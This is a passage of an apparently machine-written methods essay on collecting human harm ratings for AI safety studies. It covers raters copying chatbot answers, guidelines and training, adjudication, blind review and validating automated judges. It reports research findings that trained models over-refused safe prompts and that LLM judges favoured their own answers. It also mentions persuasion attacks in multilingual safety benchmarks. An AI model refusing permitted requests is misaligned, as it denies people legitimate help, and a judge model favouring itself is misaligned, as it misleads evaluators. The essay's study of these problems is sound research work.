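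Raters who paste items into a chatbot and copy its answers are harder to catch, because a one-word label has no writing style to examine. This also makes it hard to know how many raters do it. Attention checks offer little protection, because the chatbot does read the item. Consistency tests could make matters worse by keeping raters who copy from a chatbot and removing those who think for themselves.

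Copied answers also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Dsouza and Kovatchev had several small language models label the same conversations as the students. Most pairs of models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 among the students, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. Many of the pairs were two versions of the same model, so their high agreement was expected. Raters who all use one popular chatbot would give similar answers for the same reason.

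If half of a panel of 100 copied identical answers from one chatbot, those 50 people would contribute a single opinion with half the total weight. By Kish's formula for unequal weights, the panel would be equivalent to 100²/(50² + 50) = 3.9 independent raters, assuming that the chatbot's answer is no closer to the population's average than a random person's. The other 50 people alone would be equivalent to 50 independent raters.

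## What do guidelines and training fix?

Clear guidelines and training can stop raters from misreading the question. They can also lead raters to apply the opinions of whoever wrote the guidelines instead of their own. This helps when a study needs raters to apply a single standard, but it ruins a study meant to measure what the raters themselves consider harmless.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

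*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own views and treats the spread of answers as the result, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one view, set out in the researchers' guidelines. The choice depends on whether a study is about a population's opinions or a written policy. Most datasets do neither. Their raters get a vague definition and fill the gaps with their own opinions, so the labels reflect neither a population's views nor a consistently applied rule.

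To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives agreement as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
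| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking raters for their opinions, and the posts that raters disagreed about did not differ systematically between the two groups. A one-line definition of harm is therefore unlikely to make a study's labels prescriptive.

Detailed guidelines make a small panel much more reliable. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters with detailed guidelines a reliability of 0.91. It would take about 43 raters giving their personal opinions to match that. But the average of personal opinions measures how hateful people find a post, while the average under detailed guidelines measures how well the post fits the guidelines. The experiment also measured only agreement, so it can't show whether the raters applied the guidelines as their writers intended.

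### Training raters, step by step

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise, caused by inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal, caused by people's different beliefs and experiences. To reduce noise, they recommend small pilot studies, practice rounds with feedback, and short sessions. They base this advice on general good practice and did not compare trained raters with untrained ones.

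A typical training procedure has six steps. Here Anna, Ben and Carla go through it with the response about the neighbour's barking dog.

1. *Draft the rules.* The researchers write that a response is harmful if it gives practical help to someone who wants to hurt a person or an animal.
2. *Rate a shared pilot set.* All three raters judge the same 50 responses alone. As before, only Anna marks the dog item harmful.
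3. *Discuss the disagreements.* Ben doesn't count sedation as hurting the dog, and Carla gave the chatbot credit for mentioning the owner. The discussion is easier if raters have noted which rule they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes.
4. *Revise the rules.* The researchers add that drugging an animal without its owner's consent counts as hurting it, and that advice to ask first doesn't cancel instructions that work without asking. The dog item is now harmful.
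5. *Test on new items.* Rating the dog item again would only test memory. The raters instead judge a response about sedating a flatmate's cat before a party, and another about calming one's own dog during fireworks. The researchers compare the answers with their own, and return to step 3 if too many differ.
6. *Rate independently.* The researchers stop changing the rules, and the raters judge the study's items without consulting each other.

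The dog item has changed from harmless to harmful, although Ben may still think sedation doesn't hurt a dog. If 15 of the study's 500 items change the same way, the harmfulness rate rises from 8% to 11%. Papers should therefore publish the final rules along with the rate.

The test in step 5 can be strict. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on AI security, 32 people had to score at least 95% on 100 practice items before they could classify papers. Such a test can also measure the effect of the training. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared each of seven raters with a standard that three experts had set, before and after a workshop. This design can detect raters who have learned to agree with each other but not with the experts.

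### Does training raise agreement?

Three studies of other subjective tasks measured agreement at two points. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) covers emotion in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) covers psychological defences in supportive conversations, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) covers techniques of social influence. The figures are kappas for the first two studies and alphas for the third.

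| Study | Between the two measurements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DementiaBank-Emotion* | A workshop on unclear cases | 0.094 | 0.313 |
| *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* | Three rounds of discussion and rule changes | 0.496 | 0.667 |
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators* | Practice | 0.319 | 0.327 |

Practice made the raters faster, but the small rise in agreement was not statistically significant. Experts' agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405, and non-experts' stayed flat. Discussing unclear cases and revising the rules seems to be what improves agreement.

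The size of the benefit is uncertain. The raters in the first two studies judged new material after training, so memory of earlier items can't explain their improvement, but the later items may have been easier. Unlike the study by Röttger and colleagues, none of these studies had an untrained comparison group. Agreement didn't rise steadily either. In the study of psychological defences, kappa fell to 0.426 after the first discussion, when the researchers introduced a simpler procedure, and rose only in the next round. A team that stopped after one revision could have ended up with worse guidelines than it started with.

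Training also has limits when raters judge harm. The raters for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, went through three rounds of training and still reached an alpha of only 0.56 on toxicity, which is within the range of 0.46 to 0.64 for earlier toxicity datasets.

### What happens when harm is undefined

For Anthropic's widely used helpful and harmless dataset, Bai and colleagues largely left crowdworkers to decide what harm meant. Each worker therefore provoked a model in their own way and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other response became the "harmless" choice that developers train models to prefer.

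Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these preferred responses. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. The crowdworkers' prompts varied widely, from violent crime to what the model would write in alphabet soup, and the dataset doesn't record how serious each one was.

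A definition would have solved only part of the problem. When both responses are harmful and raters have to choose one, the less harmful response becomes the preferred answer, however clear the guidelines are. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute all the harmful choices to such pairs, but some were probably mistakes, since the crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers.

The auditors, who also wrote the paper, found harm hard to classify too. They judged most responses once and 400 twice. The kappa for agreement between the two judgements was 0.50, but the totals for each category hardly changed. When a reply called Black Lives Matter too confrontational, one auditor judged the reply harmful and another judged it acceptable. The overall percentages are therefore more dependable than the label on any one response.

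To see what models learn from these choices, the researchers trained three small models on the helpful part of the data alone and on the full dataset. GPT-2 Large refused almost no unsafe prompts after training on the helpful part and 61% after training on the full dataset, but it then also refused 34% of safe prompts. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The researchers detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted may have been confused replies like those crowdworkers had preferred. They also had no dataset with a clear definition of harm for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much difference better guidelines would have made.

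### Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately

*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the forced choice. Its 28 full-time raters first label each response as safe or unsafe, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They then compare two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one published example, both responses explain how to break into a government database. The raters labelled both unsafe, but judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful. Anthropic's format would have recorded the second only as the harmless choice.

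Separate questions should also reduce one kind of disagreement. If Anna and Ben both think a detailed answer is useful but dangerous, they can still disagree about which response is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. Ji and colleagues don't report how agreement differs between combined and separate questions, so we can't confirm this from their data.

Models trained on separate ratings beat their original versions on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons, while models trained on a single overall preference did so in 86.1% to 88.6%. But the researchers trained the first group with a different algorithm, one that explicitly limits harm, so the better results may not come from the ratings.

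Detailed guidelines didn't make the raters consistent. Ji and colleagues write that human labels had varied considerably "even with extensive training", so they showed raters GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning for each response. GPT-4, a quality-control team and the researchers then inspected samples of the finished work, and batches that failed GPT-4's inspection went back for new labels. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, not corrected for chance. This figure reflects the whole process, including GPT-4's influence, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

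### When instructions bias the whole panel

Everyone on a panel gets the same instructions, so any bias the instructions cause won't average out. The PKU-SafeRLHF handbook, for example, compares two refusals to explain how to hurt someone with sulphuric acid. It rates the longer one, which adds safety advice, as more helpful than a plain "Sorry, I can't help you." Raters could learn from this example to prefer refusals that lecture the user, even though the handbook also favours the shorter of two equally informative answers. Labels suggested by GPT-4 carry a similar risk, because if GPT-4 misses a danger, many raters may miss it too.

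The clearest measurement of how much instructions matter comes from outside safety research. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), raters decided whether two Chinese government directives concerned the same policy. Raters were originally instructed to mark a pair unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different. A later rule required both directives to regulate the same programme, regime or initiative. Two raters using the stricter rule agreed with each other on 88.2% of 119 pairs, but with the original labels on only 43% to 45%. Their kappa of 0.73 shows that people can apply the stricter rule consistently, but it is not evidence that the rule is better.

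The choice of rule changed which model did better. Against the original labels, a model fine-tuned on them had a kappa of 0.52 and GPT-5 had 0.26. Against 117 labels made under the stricter rule, GPT-5 still had 0.26 and the fine-tuned model fell to 0.11. One rater made these stricter labels, and many of the pairs were borderline, so the reversal might be smaller on ordinary pairs. A safety classifier trained on one laboratory's labels could have the same advantage when tested under that laboratory's rule.

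When Ferrao and colleagues had students relabel prompts from an existing safety dataset, 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and harmful. The sample contained only prompts whose original labels a classifier had disagreed with, so mistaken labels were probably overrepresented. Both the raters and the procedure had changed, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Instructions can also reduce bias. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, targeted prompts to raters reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not remove it. Röttger and colleagues cite this study and therefore recommend a diverse panel even when raters are supposed to apply a single rule.

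### Can training teach everyone the same mistake?

The main objection to training is that it can teach every rater the author's view, so that a high kappa hides the author's mistakes. Kraus and Kroll relay an example from research on television violence at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers worked hard to get their raters to agree, and succeeded, but they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

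Kraus and Kroll conclude that guidelines for subjective questions should rely on people's ordinary understanding of a concept instead of defining it exhaustively. In their study, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, after one example and one practice question. Agreement between raters was low (alpha = 0.21), but averaging about 16 ratings per question would give a reliability of about 0.81. A panel of that size can do without detailed rules, but averaging only three such raters would give a reliability of 0.44.

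Röttger and colleagues would accept detailed rules even for a highly subjective topic if the aim is to apply a particular policy. This is the best reply to the objection, because raters applying a written policy are supposed to reproduce its writers' view. Publishing the policy lets readers see that view and dispute it.

The reply covers only claims about the policy. If the researchers wrongly believe that an antihistamine is safe for any dog, training 300 raters to agree with them does not make the advice safer. Trained raters also cannot show what the chatbot's users find harmful. A study of users' opinions should limit training to practical matters, such as judging the response rather than the request, and let raters decide what counts as harm.

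Raters can also misread a policy in the same way, so even a prescriptive study needs a check from outside the panel. The policy's writers can label a sample of new items without seeing the raters' answers. Researchers can also give the same items to untrained people from the target population to find out how far the policy departs from public opinion.

### Discussion, adjudication or majority vote?

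Trained raters still disagree on some items, and a prescriptive study usually needs one label per item. Researchers can take a majority vote, have the raters discuss the item, or ask an expert to decide (adjudication).

Having an adjudicator settle disagreements between two raters is better than taking a majority vote of three only to the extent that the adjudicator knows the policy better than the raters do. If two raters each apply a policy correctly to 80% of items and make independent errors, then out of 100 items they will agree on the right label for 64, agree on the wrong label for 4, and disagree on 32. If a third rater of the same ability decides the disputed items, about 90 labels will be right, the same as with a majority vote. If an expert who is right 95% of the time decides them, about 94 will be right.

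Neither method corrects the four items that both raters got wrong in the same way. There would be more such items if training had taught the raters a shared misreading. An adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which the raters agreed.

*Protection Is Not One Event* used a third reviewer to adjudicate disagreements between the first two. Kappa before adjudication was 0.87, but the task was to classify research papers, which is probably less subjective than judging harm. The three safety experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) labelled chatbot responses independently, and the majority label became the standard. The researchers reviewed disagreements only after recording the original labels, so the review could not affect measured agreement.

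A majority of ordinary raters can come close to an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled hate speech in German TikTok comments, and an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The average kappa was 0.47 between crowdworkers and 0.65 between the expert and individual crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers differed only through independent random errors, someone who shared their view and made no errors would have a kappa of about √0.47 ≈ 0.69 with them. The expert came close to that, so the expert seems to have held nearly the same view and applied it more consistently than individual crowdworkers did. A majority vote is meant to recover that shared view by cancelling out individual errors.

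Discussion can reveal facts that a vote would miss. Carla might point out that some antihistamine tablets also contain a decongestant that is poisonous to dogs, and Ben might change his label for a good reason. But if Anna supervises both their theses, they may give in to her. Labels given after a discussion are no longer independent, so researchers should measure agreement using the labels that raters gave beforehand.

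Regular discussion within small groups can also lead the groups to judge differently from one another. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) trained raters of Myanmar posts in pairs, had them exchange feedback after each cycle, and tracked agreement within each pair. Partners could come to agree more with each other while the pairs developed different standards, and only items rated by more than one pair would reveal this. Discussion is therefore most useful during training, when researchers can turn what they learn from it into a rule for all raters.

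## What does blind review fix?

A rater who knows which model wrote a response may judge the model's reputation instead of the text. Clear guidelines don't prevent this, because raters who share an expectation can misapply a rule in the same way. Blind review hides information that could sway raters and that they don't need to judge the response.

### Four things to hide

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot is safer than the old one. Anna, Ben and Carla work there and will judge responses from both. The table lists what the laboratory could hide from them.

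| Hidden from the rater | Bias this removes |
|---|---|
| Which model or training method produced the response | Leniency towards the model the rater hopes or expects will do well |
| The study's hypothesis | Looking for the predicted result |
| Other raters' votes | Copying, or giving in to a senior colleague |
| An automated judge's label | Accepting the label instead of judging the response |

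Hiding the model's name is not enough to prevent bias if raters know the hypothesis. A rater who has heard that the new version should refuse more politely can guess that a polite refusal came from it and judge that refusal more kindly. Authors always know their own hypothesis, which is a good reason to have other people do the rating.

Hiding raters' labels from one another preserves the benefit of having several raters. If Ben and Carla see Anna's label and always follow it, the panel is only as accurate as Anna, even though its members agree perfectly.

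### Evidence from clinical trials

The best measurements of this bias come from medicine, where trials often depend on someone's judgement of whether patients improved. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, assessors who knew the patients' treatments and assessors who didn't judged the same yes/no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

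Unblinded assessors overrated the experimental treatments compared with blinded assessors. On average, their odds ratio for failure under the experimental treatment was 36% lower (ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.96).

A few mistakes were enough to produce this bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in a typical trial. The same can happen with harm ratings. Suppose the old and new chatbots each give 50 harmful responses out of 500, and Anna rates 15 of the new one's as harmless. Its measured harmfulness rate falls from 10% to 7%, and the odds ratio is 0.68 instead of 1. Yet Anna would still agree with a perfect rater on 98.5% of the 1,000 responses.

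Unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups of patients, but more so towards those on the experimental treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors did in that group and 18% fewer in the control group. Equal leniency would largely have cancelled out when the groups were compared, so the false benefit comes from the difference in leniency.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), found a similar pattern in 16 trials with graded scales. Unblinded assessors overestimated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, which was 68% of the effect that blinded assessors measured, though the confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

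The largest gap came from a trial of a wrinkle filler in which investigators rated patients they had treated themselves. These investigators found an effect of 1.57 standard deviations, while three others who judged photographs without knowing the treatment found 0.47. The rating scale had a reported reliability of 0.87, so good agreement did not prevent the gap. This trial is the closest parallel to papers whose authors rate their own system's outputs. In Mei and colleagues' audit, about one in eight of the papers that described their raters did this.

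The bias can also favour the control treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the new treatment by 27% in seven trials but favoured the control in four others. Those four compared an oral drug with a control group given the same drug intravenously, and the assessors may have expected the intravenous version to work better. Researchers who set out to show that a training method makes models dangerous could likewise overestimate the harm.

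Later evidence suggests a smaller average bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies, covering 83 trials, that had compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial. Unblinded assessments exaggerated treatment effects by 14% on average (a ratio of 0.86). *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no difference for side effects of medicines, across 858 trials. But separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, so comparisons within a trial are more convincing.

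Even those comparisons are flawed, because in ten of the 16 trials with graded scales, blinded assessors used a different procedure, such as judging a video instead of examining the patient. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations in these trials and 0.09 in the six where the procedures matched, and the interval for those six includes zero. The difference between the two groups of trials could be due to chance. Still, blinded and unblinded raters of a chatbot's response read the same words, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for alignment experiments.

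None of these percentages can be used to correct a harmfulness rate. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction even in medicine, because the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials. But alignment studies share the conditions that allowed the bias: a subjective outcome and an assessor who may want a particular result.

### Does a label change how people read a text?

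Experiments that change only the stated author of a text are closer to a rater's work. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapping the correct labels raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points, from a minority of choices to a majority.

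Some of this effect may be due to Queneau's fame, since the labels named him. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels on language models but not on people.

Authorship labels can also lead raters to overlook faults. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but different groups of raters saw different labels. Comments with faulty logic averaged 3.35 under the label "written by human", 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. If harm ratings work this way, a trusted name would make little difference to the ratings of harmless responses but would lead raters to miss some of the harmful ones.

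Other experiments have found almost no effect. In the first of two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice from humans and GPT-4. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. Human advice averaged 3.64 and 3.52 under the same labels. The label's effect was not significant at the researchers' strict 1% threshold, but the real author made a clear difference. The researchers had selected the most human-sounding texts, which may have made the AI label less believable, although they excluded people who couldn't recall their instructions.

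Label effects therefore vary from almost nothing to about one point on a five-point scale. All three experiments compared humans with machines, and none measured harm, so they can't show how much the labels "our new model" and "the old model" would influence a safety panel. Hiding the names takes so little effort that researchers don't need to know the size of the effect first.

### Suggestions from a machine

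Showing raters a language model's label can change their answers far more. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from discussions of health and vaccines in New York, and raters could apply any of 20 tags, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

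When raters did not see GPT-4's tags, a majority of raters chose 40% of them. When other raters saw the tags first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five raters chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a paper that reported agreement would appear to have better data.

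The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. The researchers scored its tags with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. A second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The content of the results changed too, with unaided raters finding 4 quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data and raters with suggestions finding 19.

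Raters with suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster. Some of the suggestions may have been right, since it's easy to overlook a tag in a list of 20, but the study has no independent set of correct answers to check them against. Raters might overlook less when answering a yes/no question about harm. But even if GPT-4 improved the labels, researchers could not use them to test GPT-4. The same applies to PKU-SafeRLHF, whose raters saw GPT-4's label and reasoning.

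A team that wants a machine to suggest labels can ask raters to submit their own label before they see the suggestion. If it also records the label they choose afterwards, it can use the first label to test the machine and the second to catch oversights.

### A protocol for blind rating

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a procedure for hiding the source of responses, though its judges are language models. A version for human raters could have five steps:

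1. *Strip identifying text.* Someone who won't be rating removes model names and company names, and gives all responses the same layout. They keep anything that could affect a user, such as a warning in bold.
2. *Give every response its own random code.* If all of one model's responses carry the label "B", a rater who recognises one of them has identified the rest.
3. *Mix the models within each session.* Each rater gets a different random order. When raters compare pairs, each model should come first half the time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which also used automated judges, put its baseline first in exactly 40 of every 80 pairs and hid the models' identities separately.
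4. *Keep the key away from the raters.* A colleague outside the panel holds the list that links codes to models. Nobody opens it until the raters have submitted their labels and the team has fixed its rules for excluding data.
5. *Ask for guesses.* After rating, each rater guesses which model wrote a sample of the responses and gives a reason.

Raters' guesses about which model produced a response are easy to misread, because raters can guess correctly without recognising either model's style. Suppose 30% of the old model's responses are harmful and 10% of the new one's. A rater who guesses "old" for every harmful response and "new" for every harmless one will be right 60% of the time, since (30% + 90%)/2 = 60%. A better test uses responses to innocent prompts, such as requests for recipes, where raters can't use harmfulness as a clue.

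Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against blinding only a small sample as a check on unblinded ratings, because such samples are too small to detect the bias. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that no analysis reliably removes the bias once it is there.

Papers should also describe how they kept raters blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five gave no method for maintaining it.

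### What raters can still recognise

A response can reveal its source through style alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four other models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the researchers told the models to write plain text. Even after another model had rephrased the responses, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time.

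Versions of the same model are sometimes harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But it could tell a Qwen model from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time. Blinding may therefore work well when raters compare two similar training runs, but badly when they compare a model before and after safety training.

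Human raters will usually do worse than the classifier because they haven't studied 10,000 labelled examples. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists had some difficulty telling a therapist's answers from a chatbot's, but still scored well above chance.

A source is easier to recognise when someone can combine many of its responses. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested ten models under code names and identified all ten from one-word answers to more than 90 questions. With only the 20 most useful questions, it identified eight. Giving each response its own code makes it harder for a rater to collect clues this way.

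Authors are the hardest raters to blind because they know how their method tends to shape responses. If they trained a model to follow every refusal with a safer suggestion, they will recognise the pattern at once. They may also favour it without recognising it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly found that language models ranking answers to medical questions favoured their own when names were hidden, and that showing the names did not strengthen the preference. A team that can't find outside raters should at least disclose that its authors did the rating.

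Blinding also does not correct for a panel's shared background. If everyone in the laboratory likes short refusals, they will favour the model that writes them, even if its users find those refusals cold.

### When raters need more context

Raters often can't judge harm without knowing the situation. Advice on sedating a dog may be harmless if the user is an owner preparing for fireworks, but it could be dangerous if the user is annoyed by a neighbour's pet. Blind raters should therefore see the user's question and any earlier messages that affect its meaning.

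Blinding is harder when the context reveals the experimental condition. Suppose the new chatbot differs from the old one only in a hidden instruction from its developer to be cautious. Raters who judge the effect on users don't need to see that instruction, because users don't see it either, but raters who judge whether the chatbot followed its instructions do. The second group can rate each response without the instruction, submit their ratings, and then rate it again with the instruction visible. The study should report both sets of ratings, since any change could come from the useful context or from knowing the condition.

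Sometimes a response is harmful because a machine wrote it. "I felt the same after my own divorce" may comfort a reader when it comes from a person, but it is deceptive when it comes from a chatbot. Researchers can tell raters that every response comes from a chatbot without telling them which one.

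## Can a few people validate an automated safety judge?

A study that puts thousands of prompts to several models produces more responses than people can read. Researchers usually have an automated judge label all of them, ask a few people to label a sample, and report how well the judge agrees with them. If agreement is good, they publish a harmfulness rate based on the judge's labels. The credibility of every result therefore depends on the few people who labelled the sample.

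### Four recent checks

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 employees of the researchers' company labelled 3,000 of them. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive wording gets models to comply with harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Two employees of the researchers' institution scored 100 responses per language without knowing which model had written them.

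*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 51,000 prompts and responses based on AI regulations in 13 language settings. Five language models decided whether each text broke a particular rule, and the researchers kept only the texts on which at least four agreed. Ten crowdworkers then rated each text in a sample of 1,040.

The last check concerns customer-service agents, not safety. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) created pairs of conversations by instructing an agent to do better in one than in the other. Two automated judges removed pairs in which they did not detect the intended difference. Six people from the researchers' company, in two groups of three, also judged which conversation was better.

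| Dataset | Labels that people checked | Raters | Items | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSafe | GPT-4o's | 18 in total | 3,000 | Kappa 0.64 |
| IndicSafeEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash's | 2 per item | 100 per language | Hindi: kappa 0.70 (five-point scale), 0.84 (safe/unsafe) |
| BabelSafe | Shared by at least 4 of 5 models | 10 per item | 1,040 | 81.6% of single ratings |
| PADMÉ | Intended differences that both judges saw | 3 per item | 104 | 84.6% of majority votes |

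These figures can't be used to rank the four sets of labels, because only some are corrected for chance. If half of BabelSafe's sampled texts were unsafe, its 81.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63, almost the same as IndicSafe's. BabelSafe's figure also covers only texts on which nearly all the models had agreed, and these were probably easier to label.

A validation check can also use a different threshold from a paper's main results. Mondal and colleagues counted scores of 3 and above as unsafe when they compared the judge with human raters, but their main results count only 4 and 5 as successful attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B in Punjabi, about 65% of responses scored 4 or 5 and another 25% scored 3, so the attack rate would be about 65% or 90%, depending on the threshold. The judge and the raters agreed perfectly on Punjabi at the lower threshold (a kappa of 1.00), but this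 doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a 3 from a 4.

### How precise is a kappa from 100 items?

Suppose a judge and a rater each label half of 100 responses harmful, and they agree on 85. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. Its standard error is approximately

√(Ao × (1 − Ao)/N) / (1 − Ae)

which gives √(0.85 × 0.15/100)/0.5 = 0.071. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84. Labelling 400 responses would halve its width. With only 100, a team can't tell a mediocre judge from a good one.

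This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of responses. A different rater might agree with the judge much more or much less. In PADMÉ, where everyone in a group judged the same 75 pairs, kappa between two people ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. IndicSafe has a much larger sample, but its 18 raters covered 12 languages, so some languages may have had only one or two raters. The judge's kappa was 0.69 for Hindi and 0.57 for Nepali, and the difference could come from the raters as easily as from the judge.

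### When the raters are less reliable than the judge

Raters' mistakes limit how closely even a perfect judge can agree with them. If half the responses break a policy and a rater labels 85% of all the responses correctly, a perfect judge will agree with the rater on 85%, for a kappa of 0.70. A judge that is right 85% of the time would get the same kappa against a perfect rater, so readers can't tell from kappa alone whether the judge or the rater made the mistakes.

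A second rater helps separate these cases. If Ben is as accurate as Anna and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 74.5% of responses (0.85² + 0.15²), a kappa of 0.49. A judge that agrees with people better than they agree with one another is probably more accurate than they are. Under these assumptions, a judge's kappa with one rater can be at most the square root of the raters' kappa with each other (√0.49 = 0.70). Comparing the judge with the majority label of three such raters would raise the maximum to 0.88.

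Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.67 between human raters. If that is correct, GPT-4o, at 0.64, agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other. However, they also give 0.67 as GPT-4o's agreement with people when near misses get partial credit, so the figure for the raters may be a mistake.

### Shared guidelines, shared mistakes

The square-root rule fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes, which is more likely when they follow the same instructions. IndicSafe's raters followed a guideline that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, and IndicSafeEval's raters used the same policy and scoring rules as the judge. Sharing instructions is the right way to check whether a judge applies a policy as people do, but it can't reveal a fault in the policy.

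IndicSafe defines "unsafe" to include factually incorrect answers. If a model gets the capital of Kerala wrong, the judge and the rater can both correctly label the answer unsafe, even though it harms nobody. The two models with the highest unsafe rates, 50% and 46%, were small and fairly old, so some of their "unsafe" answers may have been wrong but harmless.

A guideline can also leave out a danger. If it treats over-the-counter medicines as harmless, the judge and all three raters will approve the antihistamine for the neighbour's dog. A vet who labels some of the responses without seeing the guideline or the judge's labels could catch the mistake.

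### A balanced sample can hide false alarms

Researchers often check equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses so that the sample contains enough of each. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of each kind. The table compares a balanced sample with 10,000 ordinary responses, 1% of which are harmful.

| | Balanced sample of 100 | 10,000 ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 45 | 90 |
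| Harmful, missed | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless, flagged | 5 | 990 |
| Harmless, passed | 45 | 8,910 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Harmfulness rate according to the judge | 50% | 10.8% |

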